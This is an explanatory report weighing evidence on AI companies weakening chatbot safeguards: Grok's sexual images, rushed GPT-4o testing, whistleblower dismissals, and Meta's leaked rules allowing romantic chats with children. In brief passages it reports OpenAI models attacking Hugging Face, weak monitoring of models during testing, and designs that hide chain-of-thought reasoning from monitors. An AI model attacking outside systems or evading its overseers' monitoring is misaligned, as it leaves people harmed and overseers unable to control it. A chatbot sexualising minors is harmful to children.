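Musk did not answer the Post's questions, but he had commented on the scandal on X in January, saying he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal because its operating principle is to obey the laws of each country or state, and that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts produced something unexpected, xAI would fix the bug immediately. He also said Grok's adult settings would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans" in the United States.

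These statements do not address most of the complaints. Many of the images showed real adult women in tiny bikinis, so the people shown were neither naked nor underage. The appeal to local law also set a lower standard than xAI's own acceptable use policy, which prohibited depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner" even where that was legal. Users who typed a plain request under a photograph were not hacking the chatbot.

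Musk did not comment to the Post, but his public remarks give some support to the staff accounts of why restrictions were loosened. In August 2025 he promoted Grok's "spicy mode" by arguing that sexual material had helped earlier technologies like VHS succeed. In early January, as criticism of the images grew, he boasted that Grok was reaching first place in app stores. Siddiqui and colleagues cite the market research firm Sensor Tower, which found that daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72 percent higher than in the same period of December. News coverage of the scandal may have caused part of that rise, so the figure does not show that sexual content by itself brought in users.

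xAI then advertised for safety staff, including someone to build models that detect abusive content and child safety violations. The vacancies fit the claim that the company had too few such people, although a company under investigation in several countries would probably want to hire them anyway.

### The Verge's interviews and the problem of overlap

About eleven days after the Post's article, Field (2026) reported in The Verge on interviews with two more former employees, both anonymous. The article, *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, responded to a run of departures that had left xAI with six of its twelve founders. According to Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, those leaving included Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety and who thanked Musk in his farewell post.

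The first source, who had left earlier in 2026, told Field that "Safety is a dead org at xAI". He said Grok had turned towards sexual content partly because the company let its safety team go, and that little or no safety review of the models remained beyond basic filters for things like child abuse images. He also said staff used an all-company group chat on X, which included Musk, to make many decisions about what to release. If so, the chat's history could show who approved a given release.

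The second source had left before the restructuring that Musk announced that week. He said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", that engineers immediately made changes live for users, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. In his view, Musk was actively trying to make the model "more unhinged" because Musk equated safety with censorship.

Both accounts describe loosened restrictions, but they conflict on the details. "Zero safety" cannot be literally true if the company still ran filters for child abuse images. The first source's claim that the company let the safety team go is also hard to reconcile with the three leaders' announcements that they were leaving, unless xAI dismissed other people or the announcements were a polite way to describe dismissals. Without relying on either source, Field could check that the organisation chart Musk shared on X did not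 mention a safety team.

The Verge's sources could be the same people as the Post's. Both outlets spoke to former xAI staff within a few weeks, neither gives job titles for most of them, and Field's description of her two sources doesn't rule out that they had also talked to the Post. Gold's source at xAI could be one of them too. The Verge's two sources and the Post's half-dozen or more therefore can't be assumed to be at least eight separate witnesses. Field mentions the Post's reporting, so her sources may also have read it before they spoke to her. The Verge adds new claims, mainly about the group chat and the missing review, but each comes from only one person.

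Other outlets repeat these accounts without adding witnesses. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* and Futurism's *Safety Last* both quote the same two people from The Verge. The Independent's *Inside Grok’s pivot to porn*, by Dodds, retells the Post's investigation with small changes that each make the story a little stronger. The Post's "more than a half-dozen" former employees, only some of them anonymous, become at least seven anonymous ones. The two or three people responsible for major harms become xAI's "entire safety team", and an estimate of 23,000 images that appeared to show children becomes 25,000.

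Musk disputed what the departures meant. He said xAI had reorganised to work faster, which "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi summarises Musk as saying that safety teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that safety is everyone's job at xAI. Even if the people who build the product are responsible for safety, someone still has to check a change before users get it. Thezvi notes that Musk did not address the claim that engineers pushed everything straight to production.

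### GPT-4o's week of testing

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted, that OpenAI had compressed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Later lawsuits over ChatGPT rely on this account.

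A representative of the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, also spoke to the Post and confirmed much of the story. The tests did take place within a single week and the timing had been "squeezed", but the representative thought a week was enough. The team had rehearsed for weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The Safety Advisory Group knew in advance that it would have little time to analyse the results.

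OpenAI's spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had carried out extensive internal and external tests, had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future. The representative recalled the team's conclusion more bluntly as "Let's not do it again."

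Both sides agree that the tests were done in a week and under pressure, but they disagree about whether this made the tests worse. That agreement makes this account more reliable than most of what former staff have said about xAI. But the tests were for catastrophic risks, and many employees expected the model to pass. A family suing over ChatGPT's conversations about suicide can use the episode to argue that OpenAI put a launch date ahead of careful review. The episode is poor evidence that longer testing would have caught those conversations, because the tests weren't designed to find them.

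OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The New York Times later reported, in an article carried by DT Next, that two OpenAI employees had emailed executives months before the attack to warn that the company was not properly monitoring new models during testing. OpenAI replied that it takes such concerns seriously. The warnings were about security in testing, not what a chatbot may say to the public.

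### How much weight anonymous accounts can bear

A newspaper that grants anonymity normally knows who the source is and can check whether the person was in a position to know. Readers have to trust that it did so, and they can't judge whether the source has a grudge, a job at a competitor or shares in the company. They can look into such motives when the source is named. Ashley St. Clair told the Post under her own name that Musk often showed her messages in which he told xAI engineers to make Grok more "based". Readers can weigh her account knowing that she was also in a custody dispute with him and had sued xAI over images of herself. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) covers Devin Kim's lawsuit over his dismissal from xAI. Because Kim is also named, the company can contest his claims in detail.

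Staff accounts are most useful for events that cannot be detected in the product. Outside testing of Grok could not have revealed that X's safety teams had warned management, or that labellers were once told to skip sexual material. Staff can also establish the order of such events, which matters when a company later describes a harm as an unexpected bug. Their reports of what executives asked for in meetings are better evidence of motive than their opinions about what those executives were thinking. For example, a colleague can confirm or deny that Musk promoted a particular metric, but "Safety means censorship to him" is an interpretation of his thinking, even if his public statements make it plausible.

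Gold's source questioned whether xAI still used tools from Thorn and Hive, two outside companies, to detect child abuse images. Thorn told CNN that it no longer worked directly with X, and Hive did not respond. Thorn's answer supports the source's suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because the answer was about X and the source had asked about xAI.

It is harder to tell from staff accounts how often something happened. Sources say "often", "regularly" or "repeatedly", and repeated warnings could mean three messages or three hundred. Each employee also sees only a small part of the company. Someone on the audio team hears the sexual conversations sent for training but doesn't know what share of all conversations they make up.

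Staff also can't easily tell what caused the wave of images. In the last weeks of 2025, xAI lost three safety leaders, Musk complained about restrictions, and the company offered image editing to all X users. Any of these might have contributed, and the last could have been enough by itself. Someone who left over one of them will tend to give it more weight.

The reporting includes few accounts from people who stayed. Reporters find former employees more easily, and Field's article includes an appeal for tips, which is more likely to attract people with a complaint. Current xAI employees who disagreed with the critics would have had little reason to call, and those who agreed would have had good reason to stay silent. Leaving out current employees can omit important facts. In the GPT-4o story, the fallback plan to release an earlier version came from the Preparedness representative, who still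 worked at OpenAI. Without that interview, readers would have known about the launch party but not the fallback plan.

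## Resignations and dismissals of staff who objected

Between September 2025 and October 2026, xAI dismissed an engineer who had warned about Grok, and OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and later three safety researchers who wanted closer outside scrutiny of its models. All five have disputed their dismissals under their own names, mostly over the companies' motives. The motive matters because staff who expect to lose their jobs for objecting will object less, whatever powers a safety framework gives them.

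### How retaliation differs from an ordinary dismissal

An employer retaliates when it punishes a worker for something the law protects, such as reporting a suspected crime. The employer may still dismiss a safety researcher for poor work, harassment or leaking, even if she has recently objected to a launch. A court therefore has to decide whether the employer would have dismissed her if she had not objected.

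These dismissals are most likely to reach court in California. Under section 1102.6 of the state's Labor Code, the worker must show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal, even if it wasn't the main reason. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway for legitimate reasons.

Timing is usually the easiest evidence of retaliation to get. Section 98.6 of the same code creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if the employer acts against someone within 90 days of their protected report. But timing is weaker evidence when a person objects every month, because any action against them would follow a recent objection.

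A company's reason for dismissing an employee who objected is more credible if it is specific and was written down before any dispute began. A reason that keeps changing suggests a pretext. Silence towards the employee is more revealing than silence in public, because the company may have privacy or legal grounds for telling the public nothing.

The best evidence of why a company dismissed a critic is often how it treated comparable staff. If ten engineers broke the same rule and only the critic lost her job, breaking the rule probably wasn't the whole reason. That evidence is in personnel files, which outsiders rarely see unless a lawsuit reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

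### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built software that staff used to collect training data and test Grok. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), written by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, gives the fullest account of events, but it argues his side of the case.

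According to the complaint, in December 2024 Kim warned Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founder who supervised him, and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that xAI was putting too few resources into safety. In January he said that Grok could give usable instructions for bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed tougher tests for biological risk and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He and Hendrycks had also begun to study whether Grok treated racial groups differently, and Kim told Ba that the model was biased. Ba allegedly answered warnings from Kim, Hendrycks and others with "AI safety is useless", and resisted building guardrails into Grok 4.

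In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X. Kim's lawyers blame clumsy instructions that xAI wrote to overcome a possible bias in the model, which roughly matches the company's admission that a faulty prompt was responsible. Kim then moved full-time to the AI safety team. In August he sent the legal department a written report on discrimination by the model, and Ba received a copy. On Friday 12 September he updated Elon Musk on the project, and he and Hendrycks planned a demonstration for around the following week.

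On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim called Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for the decision, and Ba made Kim end the call.

The timing favours Kim, since Ba dismissed him one working day after he briefed Musk. But by his own account Kim had been complaining for nine months, and xAI promoted him in the month he began complaining. His lawyers could answer that his findings had only recently reached Musk, who could act on them against Ba's wishes.

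Ba's stated reason is ambiguous, because a project that is "not working out" may be a bad project or one whose results a manager dislikes. Kim says Hendrycks told him later that night that Ba had repeatedly changed his explanation. That would be good evidence of a pretext, but Kim did not hear the conversation, so much depends on what Hendrycks would say under oath. xAI would probably question Hendrycks's neutrality. CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president a week before Kim sued.

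xAI could also point to Kim's own announcement. In October 2025 he wrote on X, "September was my last month at xAI!", and praised the systems his team had built, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims*. This is weak evidence of a friendly parting, because people looking for work seldom advertise that they were fired.

The lawsuit complicates former staff's claim that the pressure to loosen Grok came from Musk. Kim alleges that Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him. In August 2025, Ba allegedly misrepresented a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid tests that European rules required, and Musk had to intervene. Musk also allegedly told Kim that Ba could not name any rubric that xAI used to evaluate its models.

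Both accounts could be true because they concern different risks. Musk might want to test whether a model would help someone with anthrax and still resent its refusal to draw someone in a bikini. Kim's lawyers also say that Musk wanted models that rejected anything he saw as "woke", so they do not present him simply as an advocate of caution. On the night of his dismissal, Kim asked Musk to reinstate him, and Musk did not reply. Kim also has a legal reason to distinguish Musk's position from Ba's. If Musk wanted testing, Kim's reports exposed Ba's failure to provide it, which gives Ba a motive for the dismissal. The complaint makes it harder to argue that Musk opposed all safety work, but it offers little evidence of his attitude to sexual content.

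Kim's lawyers call his concerns "remarkably prescient" because Grok later produced sexual images of real people, including minors. None of the specific warnings they list was about such images. The closest is his December 2024 complaint about resources, which followed the release of Grok's image generator.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Two days after the filing, eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) noted that the claims had not been tested in court. Ba is not a defendant, although the case turns largely on his motives. He left xAI in February 2026 and returned to the University of Toronto as an assistant professor, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*.

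### Ryan Beiermeister and the adult mode

Of the five, only Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, is known to have opposed a specific plan to loosen what a chatbot says to the public. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced a mode that would allow erotic conversations, according to The American Bazaar. Beiermeister spoke out against the plan, and OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence.

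The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, citing people familiar with the matter for the date and the leave. The Currency republished the report as *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. OpenAI told Beiermeister that the dismissal was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She said, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* also reports this denial.

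The dismissal came about three months after Altman's announcement, soon enough that Beiermeister's opposition to the adult mode may have been a reason, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was. The date of the colleague's complaint would be better evidence. If he complained before she began to oppose the adult mode, her opposition cannot have prompted the complaint, although it could still have affected how severely OpenAI treated her. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had investigated similar complaints against other executives and what it did about them.

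The reason she was given is more specific than those the three researchers later received. A company must deal with a discrimination complaint whatever the accused person thinks of its products, but an unfounded complaint could equally be a convenient way to remove a critic. The public evidence does not strongly favour either explanation.

There is stronger evidence that the executive responsible for product policy opposed the plan for an adult mode. OpenAI dismissed her while the adult mode was still only planned, so her dismissal does not show that the company had launched it over her objection. Any written advice she gave would show whether she opposed erotica itself or doubted that OpenAI could keep children from accessing it. OpenAI could address the second concern with a better age check.

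### Three safety researchers at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. They had publicly disagreed with the company about dangerous AI agents and the pace of development, which had little to do with what ChatGPT may say to users. But the case affects all outside scrutiny, because evaluators who examine a company's systems from within rely on its staff to talk to them.

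*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reconstructs the events. Balesni had been campaigning to keep models' chains of thought readable. These are the notes a model writes as it works through a problem, and researchers use them to catch misbehaviour. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it on OpenAI's Slack, in a channel that included the company's chief scientist, and later wrote a similar proposal. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

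Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with the inquiry, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and Signal.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three say they never gave any to anyone outside OpenAI.

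Each of the three researchers reports a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his post on X, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong.

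OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes their statement at length, including the assurance that OpenAI does not fire employees for raising concerns. The company told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It also accused them of a "pattern of misconduct", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports, but did not publish details.

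The researchers' campaigning, the METR inquiry and the suspected leak all fell within a few months, so a dismissal in October fits either explanation. The lack of written reasons weakens OpenAI's case more than the timing does. The company has said that it normally keeps employment matters private, but that would not prevent it from telling the three researchers what they had done. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI had claimed an additional breach of trust without saying whether it had told the researchers what the breach was.

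Because the messages were set to disappear, OpenAI can reasonably object that staff erased the record of their conversations with an outsider during sensitive work, and the researchers have lost messages that might have cleared them. Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

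OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations and that it is extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. Those researchers would be the best comparison for the three who were dismissed. If some of the researchers also used Signal with disappearing messages and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to show what else the three had done.

OpenAI had punished suspected leaks before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Both men had also worked on long-term safety, so their dismissals don't show how OpenAI treats suspected leakers in other jobs.

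Balesni himself wrote that part of him hoped OpenAI had merely bungled the inquiry, out of "paranoia and lack of sleep" at the end of a difficult summer, which would mean there was no plan to silence anyone.

On 8 October the three dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to embed outside auditors as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its safety researchers talk freely with others in the field. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and had coordinated with board members and top executives.

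If those norms were informal, both sides could be sincere, because OpenAI may have enforced a written policy against conduct that managers had tolerated until the leak. Anthropic has tried to prevent this kind of confusion by telling its staff to share information with METR, except for certain categories such as the design of its models.

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The researchers had feared that it would use their dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR, but in November Inc. Russia reported that METR was one of four outside groups in a pilot scheme giving access to OpenAI's internal systems. Whether the dismissals have silenced other staff is harder to tell. Korbak says former colleagues are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, but his account is second-hand, and anyone who shares that fear has good reason not to confirm it publicly.

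Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the case on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. A full answer would supply some of the missing evidence about comparable staff, but a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel OpenAI to give one.

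### Resignations

Staff who resign can explain their decision themselves, so their reasons are easier to establish than an employer's reasons for a dismissal. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had been a turning point for him, and resigned days later with a public warning about human extinction. Reports on the departures of three safety leaders from xAI in December 2025 do not include their reasons.

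David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 and published an essay about it. He says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompany the company's launches, a job that would have made him unusually well placed to compare what staff found before a launch with what OpenAI told the public. His essay is one person's account, and drafts of the reports would be better evidence.

### Which objections the law protects

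The law protects workers who object on safety grounds only in some cases, depending on what they report and to whom. Four legal texts matter most for the staff of chatbot companies.

| Law | What the worker must reasonably believe | Does it cover an objection to looser content rules? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | The company is breaking a law or regulation | Yes, if the new content or the missing safeguard may be illegal |
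| California's SB 53 | The company is creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or breaking SB 53 itself | Almost never |
| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive | The company is breaking the AI Act or certain other EU laws | Sometimes, mainly for staff employed in the EU |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in 2025 | The company is breaking federal law on AI, or failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Possibly, if the danger is serious enough |

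Kim's main claim is based on Section 1102.5, which protects reports to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, even when reporting problems is part of the worker's job. The worker needs reasonable cause to believe a law was broken but does not have to be right. An engineer who warned that an image tool was producing sexual pictures of children would therefore have a strong claim to protection. Some objections to looser rules on self-harm could qualify too, because SB 243, a California law in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content.

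An employee who thinks legal erotica for adults is a bad idea has no comparable protection. If Beiermeister opposed the adult mode only as unwise, section 1102.5 would probably not protect her, even if she could prove that OpenAI dismissed her for opposing it. The section might protect her if she had warned that the company would break a law protecting children.

Kim also has to connect his warnings to specific laws. His lawyers cite a federal offence of giving bomb-making information to someone known to intend violence, a California consumer law against misrepresenting a product, and a statement in California's Government Code that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI. xAI can argue that this statement is a principle and forbids nothing. The bomb-making offence is also difficult to apply, because the company would have to know what a particular user intended.

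California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, came too late for Kim, as the governor signed it two weeks after his dismissal and it took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower section covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is much the same as the one in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like help with weapons of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A worker's objection to undressing images or sexual conversations with teenagers would fall outside that definition.

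The three OpenAI researchers have a better chance under SB 53. Korbak and Balesni had warned people inside the company that it might lose the ability to monitor dangerous models, and a court could treat those warnings as reports of catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, superiors and certain colleagues. It does not list private evaluators, so what the researchers told METR or Greenblatt would probably not count. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling information, while they say it was for raising concerns. If a court accepted OpenAI's account, it would probably find that the dismissals were not retaliation for protected activity.

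In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act since August 2026. If a worker reports a breach through the proper channels and is then penalised, the penalty is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. The Act bans some manipulative systems, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age, if they cause significant harm, so a warning that a companion chatbot manipulates children might be protected. The directive also covers breaches of consumer and data protection law, which could include the misuse of people's photographs. But member states apply these rules through their own laws, so the rules offer little to an engineer in California.

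The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would come closest to covering disputes about chatbot content across the United States. As introduced, it sets no minimum number of deaths. A worker who warned that a change would lead ChatGPT to encourage suicidal users could argue that this was a substantial and specific danger to public health, but could not argue this about new rules they merely found distasteful.

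None of the four texts names a private evaluator such as METR as a safe recipient of workers' reports. Staff who talk to evaluators therefore depend mainly on their employer's permission. Without written rules, they may learn the limits of that permission only when the company dismisses them.

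## Internal documents revealed by leaks and lawsuits

An employee's message from 2024 has an advantage over an interview given after a scandal in 2026, because the scandal cannot have influenced the message. Meta's internal records on chatbot safeguards are better known than xAI's or OpenAI's. Reuters obtained Meta's chatbot rules through a leak, and New Mexico's attorney general obtained staff messages about AI companions through a lawsuit.

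### Meta's leaked chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, Meta's behaviour rules for its general assistant and its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Global News also ran the article, under the title *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

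The rules relied heavily on examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers. They allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness. One approved reply praised an eight-year-old's body. However, the rules barred a chatbot from describing a child under 13 in terms that suggested sexual desirability.

Other parts of the document were stricter. The chatbot was supposed to refuse to make naked pictures of Taylor Swift, and it could answer a request for a topless one with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. Somebody had thought carefully about how users would try to get sexual images of a real woman, which makes it a little harder to believe that the passages about children were an oversight, although different people may have written those passages.

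Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibited content that sexualises children, but conceded that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to provide the updated document, so outsiders could not check the correction.

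Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of people who approved the rules. Reviewers may have signed off on more than 200 pages without reading every example, which would make their approval a weak safeguard, or they may have read the passages and accepted them. Drafts and review comments would show which happened, but Reuters reported only on the rules. Either way, the contractors who used the document to train Meta's chatbots had the written examples to go by.

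The Wall Street Journal had reported four months earlier that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers. That report came before the leak and described the chatbots' behavior, so it is separate evidence that supports Reuters's account of the rules. Senator Edward Markey's letter to Meta quoted the passage about children and introduced it with "According to Reuters", so it is evidence of the political reaction but not additional evidence about the document.

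Reuters did not describe an earlier, stricter version of the rules, so the leak shows that Meta permitted these conversations but not that it had loosened its rules. Willison found it understandable but frustrating that Meta kept the document confidential, because such documents are some of the best descriptions of how a chatbot is expected to behave.

### What Meta's safety staff wrote in 2024

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 over child safety on its platforms. On 26 January 2026, a week before the trial, a filing in the case made public internal emails and messages about Meta's AI companions. Reuters described them in a report that LexisNexis also carried, under the title *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*. Torrez's office argued that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg, rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff"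 and declined to add reasonable guardrails.

The earliest messages date from January 2024, around the time Meta released the companions. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18, which he thought was neither advisable nor defensible. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block such companions because "it sexualizes minors".

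Other staff worried about real teenagers using the chatbots. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, wrote that teenagers might come to use the company's companions mainly for sexual interactions. He thought the company's approach was unwise and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for"?

In March 2024, two employees discussed parental controls. One wrote that "we" had pushed hard for a way to turn the chatbots off, but "GenAI leadership pushed back stating Mark decision". They also mentioned work on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use.

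This exchange is good evidence that staff asked for parental controls and that the managers in charge of generative AI refused, giving Mark Zuckerberg's decision as the reason. It is weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg decided, because the employee was relaying what the managers had said, and a manager who wants to end an argument has some incentive to invoke the chief executive. The papers cited in the filing include no message or memo that Zuckerberg wrote.

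The other records of his views are also second-hand. According to the summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, he wanted Meta to emphasise "general principles of choice and non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed", and to let adults have racier conversations about sex. He wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, according to another message from that month by an employee whose name is redacted. He also reportedly thought adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance.

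On that last point, Zuckerberg apparently agreed with Sinha and Davis, so the claim that he overrode safety staff is much stronger for parental controls than for underage characters. Stone made a similar argument, accusing the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents" and saying that even the selected papers showed Zuckerberg directing that younger users not have access to explicit chatbots. Meta's defence and the state's accusation therefore rely on the same kind of second-hand record.

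Zuckerberg's reported position covered only explicit conversations, a narrower category than romantic ones, and "at least younger teens" might not include a 17-year-old. Meta could have followed it exactly and still offered teenagers a romantic chatbot. The rules that Reuters obtained the following year permitted romantic conversations with children.

Most of these messages are about safeguards that Meta decided not to build into a new product. They show how safety staff can lose an argument before launch, but they don't document Meta loosening existing limits.

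Some news outlets made the evidence sound firmer than it was. Storyboard18's headline said Zuckerberg "overruled" safety teams, a word that does not appear in Reuters's text. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) attributed the claim to a court, although it came from the attorney general's filing and no court had ruled on it. Engadget's title, *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, is more accurate because it names the one safeguard the March exchange was about.

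### The trial and the judgment

In the week before the messages became public, Meta said it had removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it built a new version. The trial was close, and Meta knew which documents it had handed over. It had also been under political pressure since the August leak, so the timing alone does not show that the lawsuit caused the change.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid summarises the case's two trials in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). From 2 February to 24 March, a jury considered whether Meta had misled young people in New Mexico about the risks of its platforms. The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. In May, Biedscheid heard the state's claim that Meta had created a public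 nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public. He ruled for the state on 6 August and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment, and to change its platforms.

Only a small part of the judgment concerns chatbots. Biedscheid found that the harmful engagement on Meta's platforms extended to sexualised use of its chatbots, citing testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents could misuse them. In that finding, Biedscheid did not cite the staff messages or mention Zuckerberg's role.

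He restricted the chatbots because, he reasoned, Meta should have foreseen their misuse. Meta had spent considerable time in both trials explaining how teenagers get around its age checks, he wrote, yet it "expressed exasperated surprise" that they did not use chatbots as intended. He ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults there from using chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

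A court has accepted that Meta's chatbots contributed to harm and has ordered a safeguard. It did not find that Zuckerberg had refused parental controls against his staff's advice. That remains an allegation, and the "Mark decision" message is evidence for it.

The judgment could make it easier to see if Meta later loosens its safeguards. Biedscheid ordered the company to file compliance reports with the court twice a year, by 30 June and 31 December. In the part of the order on teenagers' accounts, he also barred Meta from weakening the minimum protections during the five-year term unless the state agrees in writing or the court permits it. The part on chatbots has the same five-year term but does not include that clause.

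All this depends on an appeal, which Meta said it would file, adding that it was confident in its record of protecting teenagers online (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*, 2026). Torrez expects the process to take "months, if not years" (Source NM, *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws*, 2026). The five-year term would pause during an appeal if Meta posted a bond. The measures apply only to children in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing them (Huamani and Schuettler, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026).

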